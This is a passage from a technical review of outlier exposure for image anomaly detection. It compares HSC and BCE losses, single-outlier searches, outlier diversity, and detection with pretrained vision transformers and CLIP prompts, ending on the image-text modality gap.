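HSC does better than BCE with very few outlier images, as expected from the argument about skewed data, but BCE overtakes it at 8 images on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and the birds. With about 256 random images, BCE also passes CSI's 91.6% on ImageNet-30. Liznerski and colleagues do not report BCE passing CSI on CIFAR-10, where CSI's score was higher.

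The earlier paper's 64 images and the later paper's 256 are not directly comparable, because each is the number needed to beat a different result on ImageNet-30. In 2021 the result to beat was 85.7%, from a method that itself used outliers, and in 2022 it was CSI's 91.6%. The number of images needed to beat the state of the art therefore depends as much on the competing method as on outlier exposure. BCE's error rates are more useful. It wrongly ranks about 8% of pairs of a normal image and an outlier when trained with 256 outliers, and 2.3% with the full set. A few hundred images are enough for a good detector, and adding the remaining hundreds of thousands removes nearly three quarters of its errors.

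Whether that last step is worth taking depends on the application. A person can check 256 photographs in an afternoon and remove any that are offensive, mislabelled or in fact normal, but nobody can check all 80 million images in 80 Million Tiny Images, which Liznerski and colleagues note is known to contain offensive labels. They also point out that training outliers could bias a detector towards flagging particular kinds of people or things, which makes control over the selection valuable in surveillance or content screening.

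The old intuition still holds on simpler images. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, HSC scores almost as well with one outlier as with thousands, while BCE needs many to match it. Both datasets consist of small greyscale images on which older methods without deep networks already do well.

### Why so few photographs are enough

Ruff and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a photograph gives the network much more to learn from than a handwritten letter does. A picture of a street has fine textures, edges, medium-sized parts such as windows, and a large-scale layout of colour. The network can learn something from each of these about what normal images do not look like, so one photograph serves as many examples.

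To test this, they trained on ImageNet-30 with 64 increasingly blurred outliers. Blurring removes fine detail first. AUROC fell sharply after even a little blurring, and HSC did better than BCE when the blurring was strong. AUROC declined similarly on CIFAR-10 with 128 outliers. On MNIST, HSC continued to work well and beat BCE at every degree of blur.

The team blurred the training outliers but not the normal images, so a network can reach a low loss by learning that sharp images are normal and blurred ones are not. It will then accept every sharp test outlier. The fall in AUROC could therefore mean either that fine detail carries the useful information or that the network learned to detect blur.

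A later experiment by Liznerski and colleagues avoids this problem by filtering the normal images, training outliers and test images in the same way. Its results point to a different conclusion, at least for HSC with a single outlier.

### The best and the worst single image

With one outlier, the result depends heavily on which image it is. To find out how heavily, Liznerski and colleagues searched for the images that give the highest and the lowest AUROC. Trying every image was out of the question because each trial means training a network. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over many rounds. For each normal class, the search

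1. draws 64 random images from the outlier collection;
2. trains a new detector for each one, with all the normal images and that image as the only outlier, and records the detector's AUROC on the test set;
3. refills the 64 places, giving each to the best of three randomly chosen candidates, so that good images spread and bad ones disappear;
4. replaces some candidates with similar images (each has a 55% chance of giving way to one of its 50 nearest neighbours, by pixel distance, among 10,000 random images) and occasionally replaces a pair with images close to both;
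5. returns to step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

To find the worst image, step 3 keeps the worst of three instead. One search for one class took nine days on a DGX A100, a machine built for training large networks. To reduce the computation, the team shortened training to 30 epochs, averaged only two runs per image, and used only the first ten classes of ImageNet-30 as normal classes, which they call ImageNet-10. The test outliers still came from all the other ImageNet-30 classes. On CIFAR-10 they also turned off the random changes to the images, so each network was shown exactly the same outlier about 150,000 times.

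| Single training outlier | CIFAR-10, HSC | CIFAR-10, BCE | ImageNet-10, HSC | ImageNet-10, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found | 77.7 | 69.9 | 79.3 | 75.5 |
| Worst found | 43.3 | 31.6 | 39.2 | 26.3 |

The values are AUROC in percent, averaged over the ten normal classes.

HSC does better than BCE on average with both the best and the worst outlier images. The gap between the best and worst scores is also smaller for HSC, at 34 points compared with 38 on CIFAR-10 and 40 compared with 49 on ImageNet-10, which is the clearest evidence that HSC is less sensitive to the choice of outliers. HSC is not better than BCE for every class. With ambulances as normal data, the best image gives 86.4% with BCE and 84.0% with HSC.

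The worst values are all below 50%, so a badly chosen outlier makes detection worse than chance. With dragonflies as the normal class, BCE falls to 13.6%, so it ranks most other objects as more normal than dragonflies. The likely cause is that the network learns to treat a feature of the normal data as a sign of an outlier. The worst images often share their colours with the normal data. Suppose the normal class is airplanes and the one outlier is a photograph with a lot of blue sky. If the network learns to give this photograph a high outlier score partly because of the blue, the scores of new airplane photographs also rise, while those of forklifts and strawberries do not.

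Using a single good outlier image, however, is considerably better than using none. Deep SVDD, which is nearly the same as HSC without outliers, averages 59.7% on the same ten ImageNet classes. Adding the best image found for each class raises the average to 79.3%, about what HSC achieves with 32 random images.

However, the search selected images by their AUROC on the test set, so it needed labelled examples of the outliers that the detector was supposed to catch without having seen them. Anyone who had those examples could train on them directly. The 79.3% is therefore an estimate of the most that one image can do in this set-up, and an engineer without the labelled outliers couldn't use the same search to reach it. It isn't a strict maximum, since a plain random search, which the team ran as a check, found images that averaged 79.5%. Both figures are well below the 91.6% that CSI achieves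 on ImageNet-30 with no outliers. Methods for practical use, such as those *Predictive Sample Assignment* (2025) lists for selecting informative outliers, have to judge an image without the test set.

For a ship detector, HSC's best outliers are all brownish outdoor photographs, while BCE's include greenery, stylised text and a picture that is mostly sky. Liznerski and colleagues attribute the difference to the first term of the HSC loss, which already draws the normal images together. The most useful outliers for HSC are therefore those that this term alone would not push away, and only certain images qualify. BCE has no such term, so many different images can help it.

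The filtering experiment suggests that the brown colour matters most. The team repeated the search on images reduced to their coarsest components. For CIFAR-10, they kept 16 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel, which leaves little more than a few blurred patches of colour. With the best single image, HSC then reached an AUROC of 77.5%, almost the same as the 77.7% on full images. When they instead removed the coarse components and kept the edges and fine detail, the AUROC fell to 68.8%.

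On CIFAR-10, HSC seems to get most of its benefit from one image by learning which colours and broad layouts are not typical of the normal class. This would also explain why airplanes and ships, which usually appear against sky or water, reach 85% and 87% with their best image, while horses reach only 66%. The explanation fits ImageNet-10 less well, where BCE did slightly better on fine detail alone (77.3%) than on full images (75.5%). A detector that relies on colour will also miss outliers whose colours are typical of the normal class, so the multiscale explanation may still be correct for 64 images or more, where AUROC is far higher than colour alone is likely to achieve.

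### How varied the outliers must be

Larger collections of photographs are usually also more varied. Two attempts to measure the effect of variety drew training outliers from a limited number of CIFAR-100 classes, with CIFAR-10 as normal data, and their results seem to disagree.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their ten-class classifier in 2018 and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that are flagged. Their tests had five normal images for every outlier, so random guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%.

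| Training outliers | AUPR (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 59.2 |
| 10 classes of CIFAR-100 | 78.5 |
| 30 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.1 |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 85.3 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5 |

Beyond 50 classes the result barely improved. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that diversity matters and not just size.

Liznerski and colleagues trained BCE and HSC with a single class of CIFAR-10 as normal data. They also found that AUROC rises with the number of outlier classes, but one class was already enough for a good detector. A network trained to separate automobiles from beavers is good at detecting non-automobiles in general, although the test contains no beavers. They conclude in an appendix that variety is less important than one might expect and that having many outliers is enough, but in a heading in the main text they call diversity important.

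Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. In the 2018 experiments, going from no outliers to the full collection raised AUPR by 31 points but AUROC by only 8.5, from 89.3% to 97.8%. Ten outlier classes gave about 62% of the AUPR gain. If AUROC rose in proportion, ten classes would give an AUROC of 94% or 95%, which most people would also call good.

The tests also differ. Liznerski and colleagues took both their training and their test outliers from the CIFAR datasets, so both had the same size and style. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on noise, textures, house numbers and scenes, which look nothing like the photographs of beavers or bicycles used in training.

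The most important difference is probably the breadth of the normal data. To separate automobiles from beavers, the network has to learn what automobiles look like, which also helps it detect any other object. A ten-class classifier has to stay confident on birds, trucks and ships while losing confidence on outliers, and training on beavers alone teaches it little about the difference between trucks and tractors. A 2018 result supports this explanation. Ten CIFAR-100 classes used as outliers helped a CIFAR-10 classifier a lot, but when Hendrycks and colleagues reversed the datasets and trained a classifier on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 with all of CIFAR-10 as outliers, detection hardly improved. The number of images can't be the reason, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-100 have only 5,000. However, CIFAR-10 is unusually similar to CIFAR-100, and that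 may have contributed.

Neither experiment isolates variety, because each additional CIFAR-100 class also adds 500 images. Combining two of the 2018 findings gives the closest to a fair comparison. All of CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images, gives an AUPR of a little over 85%. The same number of images from 80 Million Tiny Images does nearly as well as the full collection, which reached 90.5%. Both sets consist of small web pictures, so the five-point difference is probably due to variety. That benefit is small compared with the 26 points gained by going from no outlier classes to 50.

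The settings can therefore explain why the papers reach different conclusions, but nobody has confirmed this by training the ten-class classifier with a single outlier class, or by varying the number of classes with the number of images fixed.

### Whether near outliers help

In the single-image search, images whose colours resemble the normal data appeared more often among the worst outliers than among the best. Liznerski and colleagues take this as a sign that near outliers are less useful, which seems to contradict earlier work that found them especially valuable. In experiments on text, Hendrycks and colleagues got significantly better detection after they processed the training outliers to look more like the normal data. Without this step, the network could learn only some superficial difference in formatting. AOE, with its softer target, also depends on outliers related to the normal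 classes.

The number of outliers could explain this. A photograph of a blue curtain differs from photographs of airplanes in many ways, most of them accidental, and a network trained with the curtain as its only outlier can use any of them. With thousands of near outliers, an accidental difference that separates one of them from the airplanes fails for most of the others, so only differences that hold in general reduce the loss. The network then has to learn what distinguishes airplanes, whereas with distant outliers an easier difference is enough. Liznerski and colleagues make a similar distinction and limit their doubt to cases with few outliers.

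"Near" also means different things in these experiments. The search found images with similar colours, regardless of content. The blue curtain is near an airplane in colour, but a grey photograph of a helicopter is nearer in content. The results therefore give a reason to avoid outliers that share only their colours with the normal data when just one or a few outliers are available. They don't show that a few hundred images of related objects would do harm.

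Even with plenty of outliers, focusing on the difficult ones has a drawback. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for their classifier, it got better at detecting the hardest test outliers but slightly worse at detecting noise. A mixture of near and distant outliers is safer if the detector has to deal with both.

### Where random photographs fail

The success with a few hundred outlier images depends on the normal class being compact and the outliers clearly showing something else. Liznerski and colleagues tested cases where either condition is missing.

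In the leave-one-class-out test, with nine CIFAR-10 classes or 29 ImageNet-30 classes as normal data, both BCE and HSC needed more training outliers to perform well than they did with one normal class, and their best results were lower. With the full set of outliers, BCE reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% with one normal class, and 88.2% on ImageNet-30, compared with 97.7%. The most difficult outliers on CIFAR-10 were deer, at 77.0%, perhaps because horses counted as normal. BCE was the best method on CIFAR-10, but HSC and an older related method were marginally better on ImageNet-30, although Liznerski and colleagues describe BCE as the best in this setting.

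Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers, scored 52.2% and 49.7% on the two leave-one-class-out tests, no better than guessing. Outliers therefore matter more when the normal data is varied, even though a few of them achieve less there.

On the birds, the normal data are compact but the test outliers are close to them. Each normal class is one species, such as the blue jay, and the outliers are 199 other species. Training with random photographs of furniture and vehicles helps a network distinguish birds from other objects, but not blue jays from other birds, and BCE reached only 84.1%. Having just 30 training images per species may also have lowered the score.

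On Textures, the number of outliers made little difference, and BCE ended at 73.3%. Results were worse still on the factory defects in MVTec-AD, where HSC reached 70.1% and BCE 66.1% with all of ImageNet-22K as training outliers. Deep SVDD reached 64.0% without any training outliers, and specialised methods reach about 99%.

The averages combine very different results for different products. On photographs of tiles, outliers raised AUROC from 64% for Deep SVDD to 95% for HSC. On bottles they lowered it from 83% to 74%, and on screws HSC did worse than chance, at 42%. The low average is more reliable than any single product's result, because each figure comes from only two runs and some are very unstable. BCE's 76% on wood, for example, has a standard deviation of 21 points.

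Random photographs fail here because a screw with a damaged thread is still far more like an intact screw than like anything in ImageNet. The network can separate screws from cats and trucks without using any detail of the thread. Adding more cats and trucks doesn't change this, so the curve stays almost flat from one outlier to thousands. Photographs of other industrial parts would probably be more informative, as Liznerski and colleagues remark, but they are much harder to find. The specialised methods for this dataset use pretrained networks or artificial defects instead.

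## What pretrained networks can do with a few outlier images, a name or nothing

With CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, outlier exposure with 80 million web pictures gave an AUROC of about 75%. Fort and colleagues reached 96% on the same pair without any outliers and 98.7% with ten outlier images, because they used a network pretrained on a large collection of other photographs and then adapted it to CIFAR-100. Such pretraining reduces how much outlier information a detector needs. An engineer may have a few images of each kind of outlier, only their names, or nothing.

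### Detection without outliers

Fort and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and relates each patch to all the others. It had learned to classify ImageNet-21k, a version of the full ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier of CIFAR-100 and then took the vector $f(x)$ that the network computes just before its final layer. For each class $c$, they averaged the vectors of the training images to get a centre $\mu_c$. They also estimated a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors spread around their centres. The outlier score measures how far an image is from the nearest centre, relative to this spread:

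$$s(x)=\min_c\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. If images of one class typically differ by 0.1 in one direction and by 1 in another, a deviation of 0.5 is suspicious in the first direction but not in the second.

The Mahalanobis score gave an AUROC of 96.23%, compared with 92.08% for the maximum softmax probability and about 85% for the best earlier method. At a threshold that caught 95% of the outliers, the detector still flagged 18.7% of normal images.

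Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee this result. BiT, a convolutional network pretrained on the same data, classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than a plain vision transformer (91.6% compared with 91.0%), but its AUROC was lower (90.1% compared with 95.5%). A smaller BiT had an AUROC of 81.7%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the data. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector most readily accepted as CIFAR-100 included a fox labeled "cat" and a kangaroo labeled "deer". CIFAR-100 has classes for both animals, so the detector was right to accept them. Other accepted images showed automobiles and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars.

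Fort and colleagues tested how hard the task is for people by doing it themselves, with the roles of the two datasets reversed. They picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of both datasets and reached about 96% on 3,780 images. The vision transformer reached 98.5% in this direction, but the comparison favours the network because it ranks the images, while a person clicking on them gives only a yes or a no.

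### A few images of each outlier class

With a handful of outlier images available, Fort and colleagues add a small classifier on top of the pretrained network. For $K$ normal classes and $O$ outlier classes, the procedure

1. computes the vector $f(x)$ for every normal image and every available outlier;
2. creates a linear layer that turns this vector into $K+O$ probabilities, one for each class;
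3. repeats the outlier images so that each outlier class appears about as often as a normal class;
4. trains only the new layer, with the ordinary classification loss;
5. scores a test image by the sum of its $K$ normal probabilities, where a low sum indicates an outlier.

The number of repetitions in step 3 is

$$\Gamma=\frac{\text{number of normal images}}{\text{number of outlier images}}\times\frac{O}{K}$$

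With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, every outlier image appears 5,000 × 0.1 = 500 times, as often as all 500 images of a normal class together.

The sum in step 5 avoids a weakness of the maximum probability. Suppose an image gets 45% for "bus", 45% for "pickup truck" and 10% for the outlier class "automobile". The maximum of 45% suggests an outlier, but it is low only because the probability is split between two normal classes, which sum to 90%.

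| Outlier images per class | Outlier images in total | Not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 96.23 |
| 1 | 10 | 88.73 | 98.70 |
| 2 | 20 | 92.94 | 99.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 93.25 | 99.16 |
| 10 | 100 | 95.73 | 99.46 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 97.70 | 99.67 |

The values are AUROC in percent, with CIFAR-100 as normal data and CIFAR-10 as outliers. The first row uses the Mahalanobis score.

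Using ten outlier images removes about two thirds of the ranking errors made without any, and using a hundred removes about 86%, which leaves little room for further improvement.

Fine-tuning on normal data matters more than the number of outliers. Without fine-tuning, the network has a lower AUROC with a thousand outlier images than the fine-tuned network has with ten, and a lower AUROC with a hundred than the fine-tuned network has with none. Both versions train the new layer on all 50,000 normal images, so the difference comes from the vectors. Fine-tuning gathers the images of each normal class into a tight cluster and leaves clear space between the clusters, so one image of an automobile is enough to show roughly where automobiles lie. When the clusters are loose and overlap, the layer needs more examples to find a boundary.

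Fort and colleagues also tried putting all outliers in a single class instead of ten. This made little difference with fine-tuned vectors, so a user often doesn't need to sort the outliers by kind.

These results are not directly comparable with earlier ones on small numbers of outliers, because the ten exposed classes are also the ten test classes. "One image" means one image per class, such as one airplane, one cat and one truck, for ten in total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, restate the usual rule against such overlap, which the few-shot experiment openly breaks. The experiment measures how quickly a detector learns to recognise known outliers, and Fort and colleagues report no test on outlier classes left out of training.

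The set-up still matches some real situations. A company that retrains its model regularly can add each outlier it discovers to the next training set, so that similar ones don't get through again. But the results don't show how much ten images of airplanes, cats and trucks would help the model detect an X-ray.

A second experiment, on DNA, suggests that detection depends heavily on the pretrained vectors. The normal data were sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test outliers came from sixty classes discovered after 2016. In real samples, 60% to 80% of the sequences can come from unknown classes. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters and fine-tuned it on the ten known classes. Its AUROC was 77.5% without outliers, 84.4% with one sequence from each of the sixty outlier classes, and about 88% with a hundred from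 each. Outliers help here too, but even with 6,000 of them the AUROC is well below that reached on the CIFAR pair with ten photographs. The fine-tuned network classifies the known bacteria with 90% accuracy, so the main obstacle is probably not a failure to learn the normal classes.

### The names of the outlier classes

CLIP can compare an image with any text, which allows an engineer to describe outliers without having a picture of one. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the CIFAR-100 classes and the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, computed an image's similarity to all 110 names, and applied one softmax over the whole list. The score is again the sum of the probabilities of the normal names:

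$$p(\text{normal}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{normal}}e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{normal}}e^{z_i}+\sum_{j\in\text{outlier}}e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the scaled similarity between the image and name $i$. This involves no training, so it is outlier exposure only in a loose sense. The names enter when CLIP scores a test image.

Suppose a photograph of an automobile has a similarity of 0.24 to "bus" and 0.25 to "pickup truck", which are both normal names. At the usual scale of 100, a softmax over these two gives "pickup truck" a probability of 73%, so the photograph looks fairly normal. If the outlier name "automobile" is added, with a similarity of 0.27, it gets 84% of the probability and the two normal names share the remaining 16%, even though their similarities to the photograph haven't changed.

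| Normal data | Outliers | Normal names only | With outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.49 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.17 | 94.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.05 | 99.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.90 | 99.95 |

The values are AUROC in percent. For the house numbers in SVHN, the list of outlier names was the single word "number".

The first two rows have identical values because the normal and outlier probabilities sum to one, so exchanging the two datasets only reverses the ranking. The score also depends on how many names are in each list. When CIFAR-100 is normal, an image equally similar to all 110 names would get a normal probability of 100/110, or 91%. This offset doesn't affect AUROC, but a user who rejects only images below 50% would let many outliers through.

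The outlier names have to be informative. In another test, Fort and colleagues replaced them with the normal names preceded by "the opposite of". AUROC fell to 61.4% with CIFAR-100 as normal data and 71.9% with CIFAR-10, below the results for normal names alone. CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what a picture contains, so "the opposite of dog" may well be embedded close to photographs of dogs because it contains the word "dog". Some later methods train the negation instead of writing it by hand. Li and colleagues describe one, CLIPN, which learns a "no" prompt and a separate text encoder for it.

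Without fine-tuning, the vision transformer needed between three and ten images per outlier class to reach the 94.68% that CLIP achieves with class names. The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and the vision transformer also had 50,000 labelled normal images to train its final layer. But Radford and colleagues found something similar in ordinary classification. When they replaced CLIP's class names with a linear classifier trained on a few images per class, accuracy at first dropped, because a few images leave open which of their features matter, while a name largely settles this.

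Names are useful when an engineer can list the outliers but not photograph them. For example, someone building a detector for a recycling plant knows that batteries and gas canisters turn up among the bottles. Fort and colleagues' experiment used a complete and correct list, which few applications will have. Detection is harder when the names are proposed without knowledge of the actual outliers.

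### "A photo of something"

Liznerski and colleagues used no outlier names at all. For a detector of ships, they compared each image with two sentences, "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". If $a$ is the image's similarity to the first sentence and $b$ its similarity to the second, the outlier score is

$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{100(a-b)}}$$

For an image with $a=0.25$ and $b=0.22$, the scaled values are 25 and 22, and the score is $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 0.05. If the two similarities are swapped, the score is about 0.95. The score depends only on the difference between them. Scaling by 100 doesn't change the order of the scores, so it has no effect on AUROC.

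The second sentence provides a reference for each image. A blurred or dark photograph may have low similarity to every text, and a fixed threshold on $a$ would then reject it even if it showed a ship. Subtracting $b$ partly corrects for this.

The difference $a-b$ is also connected to the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, in which a classifier compares the density of normal data with that of a reference. In theory, CLIP's training loss is lowest when the scaled similarity equals, apart from a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. Then $e^{100(a-b)}$ is the density of the image among photographs with the caption "a photo of a ship", divided by its density among those with the caption "a photo of something". This is the theorem's ratio $h$, with photographs of "something" as the reference. An image with a difference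 of 0.03 is about twenty times as likely under the first caption as under the second. CLIP only approximates this optimum, and few people caption a picture "a photo of something", so the ratio is rough at best. But it suggests why such a vague caption can replace a collection of outliers.

The only information this detector receives about the task is the name of the normal class. It uses no normal images, although a user would need some to choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of them.

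| Normal data | Network trained from scratch with outliers (BCE) | CLIP without outliers | CLIP fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | 97.7 | 99.88 | 99.90 |
| CUB (bird species) | 84.1 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Textures | 73.3 | 90.2 | 94.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4 | 89.0 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 98.4 | 59.0 | 96.0 |
| MVTec-AD | 66.1 | 56.4 | 76.2 |

The values are AUROC in percent. The first six rows are one-versus-rest tests, and the last concerns factory defects.

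On the first five datasets, CLIP given two sentences does better than a network trained with thousands of normal images and outliers. The gains are largest on the birds and the textures, the two datasets where random photographs had been poor training outliers. People often caption web pictures of blue jays with the words "blue jay", so CLIP has had a chance to learn the species.

The results also hold when the normal data are diverse. In the leave-one-class-out test, Liznerski and colleagues used one sentence for each normal class plus "a photo of something", and used the probability of "a photo of something" as the outlier score. AUROC was 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on ImageNet-30, compared with 86.6% and 88.2% for BCE trained from scratch. Deer were again the hardest outliers on CIFAR-10, at 79.5%, possibly because "a photo of a horse", though inaccurate, still describes a deer better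 than "a photo of something" does.

### Where the sentences fail

The detector fails most clearly on MNIST, where its average of 59.0% is close to chance. Its results for single digits range from 85.2% for "three" to 24.7% for "six". For "six", it ranks most other digits as more like a six than actual sixes.

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP classified 88% of these images correctly, fewer than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, and they found almost no similar pictures in its training data. But 88% is still far better than the near-chance detection result, perhaps because classification compares ten digit names for the same image, while detection compares a single difference, $a-b$, across images. If handwritten ones have a low similarity to "something", they can look more normal than the sixes, even though CLIP would choose "one" over "six" for each of them. Adding the other nine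 digit names to the list would probably help, but these are the names of the outliers.

On MVTec-AD, CLIP scored 34.8% on bottles and 35.5% on wood, well below chance, although it reached 99.9% on leather. The low scores are partly due to the sentence given to CLIP. The class name in it identifies the object but not its condition, so a photograph of a broken bottle still fits the description.

Later methods keep the basic idea but change the sentences. According to Li and colleagues, a 2025 method called CMA adds several neutral prompts, similar to "a photo of something", to the list of class names without any training. MCM uses only the normal class names, and NegPrompt learns negative prompts from normal images. Li and colleagues also warn that the terminology can mislead. In this literature, "few-shot" usually means a few normal images, whereas Fort and colleagues mean a few outliers.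 "Zero-shot" means no normal images, but a method with that label may still use the names of outliers. The survey by Li and colleagues therefore sorts methods by whether they use outlier images and whether they use outlier texts.

### What real outliers still add

Liznerski and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on normal images and real outliers to lower the score $s(x)$ for normal images and raise it for outliers. On CIFAR-10 this raised AUROC from 98.5% to 99.6%, which closes about three quarters of the gap to 100%. On ImageNet-30 the average rose only from 99.88% to 99.90%. Even this small change is unreliable, because AUROC for the grand piano class fell from 100% to 98.4%, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 points between runs.

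The gain is larger where the sentences alone work poorly. On MNIST, the score rises from 59.0% to 96.0% with letters as the training outliers. A small network trained from scratch reaches 98.4%, so pretraining on photographs brings no advantage here. Part of the shortfall comes from unstable training. On "six", the fine-tuned model averages 88.5% with a standard deviation of 21 points, which suggests that some runs failed badly. On Fashion-MNIST, the score for sandals rises from 78.7% to 99.3%, but the score for shirts rises only from 81.3% to 84.9%, probably because shirts look like the pullovers, coats and tops among the outliers.

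In the leave-one-class-out test on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raises AUROC from 92.2% to 98.4%. Outliers therefore help more when the normal data covers a varied set of classes than when it is a single class, as they did for networks trained from scratch.

These gains don't measure the value of outliers alone, because fine-tuning also gives CLIP thousands of normal images it didn't have before. PANDA, which adapts an ImageNet network to the normal data, provides a cleaner comparison. It reaches 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without outliers and 98.9% with them. So real outliers still help a pretrained network that already has the normal images, but by only 2.7 points.

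Some engineers can't use a pretrained network. Liznerski and colleagues mention devices too small to run one, and security concerns about networks whose weights anyone can inspect. In these cases, the earlier results on collecting a few hundred outliers still apply.

### Does pretraining count as outlier exposure?

CLIP's training images surely included cats, trucks and most other things that serve as outliers in these tests. Training went through the 400 million image-text pairs 32 times, for a total of 12.8 billion images. It repeatedly pushed texts about ships away from pictures of other things, much as outlier exposure pushes training outliers away from normal data. So even when a detector built on CLIP is given no outliers, CLIP has already been trained on a great many.

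Liznerski and colleagues themselves question whether tests with pretrained models are sound, since such a model may do well on familiar outliers and fail on others. They also do not test ImageNet-pretrained methods on ImageNet-30, because they consider the comparison unfair. In CLIP's defence, they cite the overlap analysis by Radford and colleagues, which by their account removed the overlapping data and found only an insignificant drop in performance.

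Radford and colleagues estimated the effect of this overlap indirectly, without retraining CLIP on data that excluded the overlapping images. For each of 35 test datasets, they searched the training data for near-duplicates of the test images, then compared CLIP's accuracy on the full test set with its accuracy on the images without near-duplicates. Nine datasets had no detectable overlap, and the median overlap was 2.2%. The largest gain in accuracy from overlap was 0.6 percentage points, on a set of bird photographs where 12.1% of the images had a near-duplicate.

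Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check how many duplicates the search missed among 400 million images, and that the two parts of a test set may differ in difficulty. In one video dataset, for example, many of the "duplicates" were black frames between scenes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the analysis not rigorous because of this possible difference in difficulty. The paper examined a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data and concluded that similar images there had helped CLIP on tests with natural variations of familiar photographs.

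The evidence on the CIFAR images is especially uncertain. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) interprets the analysis as showing that a 5% overlap improves CLIP's results on CIFAR-100. But Radford and colleagues noticed that many of the CIFAR-100 matches were false, because at such low resolution one small bird or plane looks much like another.

Near-duplicates in CLIP's training data can't explain the detection results. An AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 means that the detector wrongly ranks 1.5% of pairs of a normal image and an outlier. Suppose 2.2% of both the normal images and the outliers have duplicates in the training data, and CLIP correctly ranks every pair containing such an image because it memorized the image. The other 95.6% of pairs then contain all the errors, so their error rate is 1.5/0.956, or 1.6%, and the AUROC without duplicates would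 be 98.4%. Even with 21.5% duplicates, the highest overlap that Radford and colleagues found in any dataset, it would be 97.6%.

However, the objection is more about familiar categories than copied images, and the overlap analysis doesn't cover familiar categories. Even if a particular photograph of a truck wasn't in CLIP's training data, other photographs of trucks were. Li and colleagues consider this problem unsolved. They warn that the leakage can inflate results on common objects, and propose tests on specialised images such as tissue samples and satellite pictures.

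The same objection applies to Fort and colleagues' vision transformer, because the classes of ImageNet-21k include airplanes, cats and trucks. Fort and colleagues also compared pretraining with and without labels. A vision transformer pretrained on images without labels reached an AUROC of 88.8% on the CIFAR pair, and one pretrained with labels reached 93.1% when they stopped its fine-tuning early to match the first one's accuracy. The labels added about four points. The network pretrained without them still beat the earlier record of 85%, though its pretraining images also included trucks.

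Pretraining on similar outliers doesn't always help a network detect them. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) tested classifiers on kinds of outliers that had appeared in pretraining. Detection was much worse when a straight boundary in feature space could not separate these outliers well. The paper's remedy is to score images by their features, without using the classifier's boundaries between normal classes.

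MNIST comes closest to a test on unfamiliar images, and CLIP without outliers does little better than chance there. This result from one dataset of handwritten digits is inconclusive, because the normal class is as unfamiliar to CLIP as the outliers are. CLIP may recognise a truck because it has seen thousands of them. That makes no practical difference for filtering holiday photographs, but it makes the 98.5% on CIFAR-10 poor evidence that a sentence can replace real outliers for examining tissue samples.

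## Training on text in place of outlier images

The sentences discussed so far are used only when CLIP scores a test image, but sentences can also serve as training outliers. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, so a classifier that takes these vectors as input works on either. An engineer can train the classifier on vectors of normal images and, as outliers, vectors of sentences, then use it on images alone.

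### The modality gap

Training on text in place of images works only if a sentence about a wolf affects the classifier much as a photograph of a wolf would. CLIP's training makes a photograph more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but their vectors can still be far apart. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy completely separate regions, and named the offset between them the modality gap.

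The gap is large. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) measured an average distance of 1.18 between the vectors of a photograph and its own caption in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The vectors have length 1, so the largest possible distance is 2, and a distance of 1.18 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only about 0.30.

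In outlier exposure, if all the normal examples are images and all the training outliers are sentences, a network can reach a low loss just by learning to tell images from text. According to *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), several earlier studies found that a flat boundary perfectly separates image vectors from text vectors. A detector that relies on this boundary accepts every image, because every image is on the normal side.

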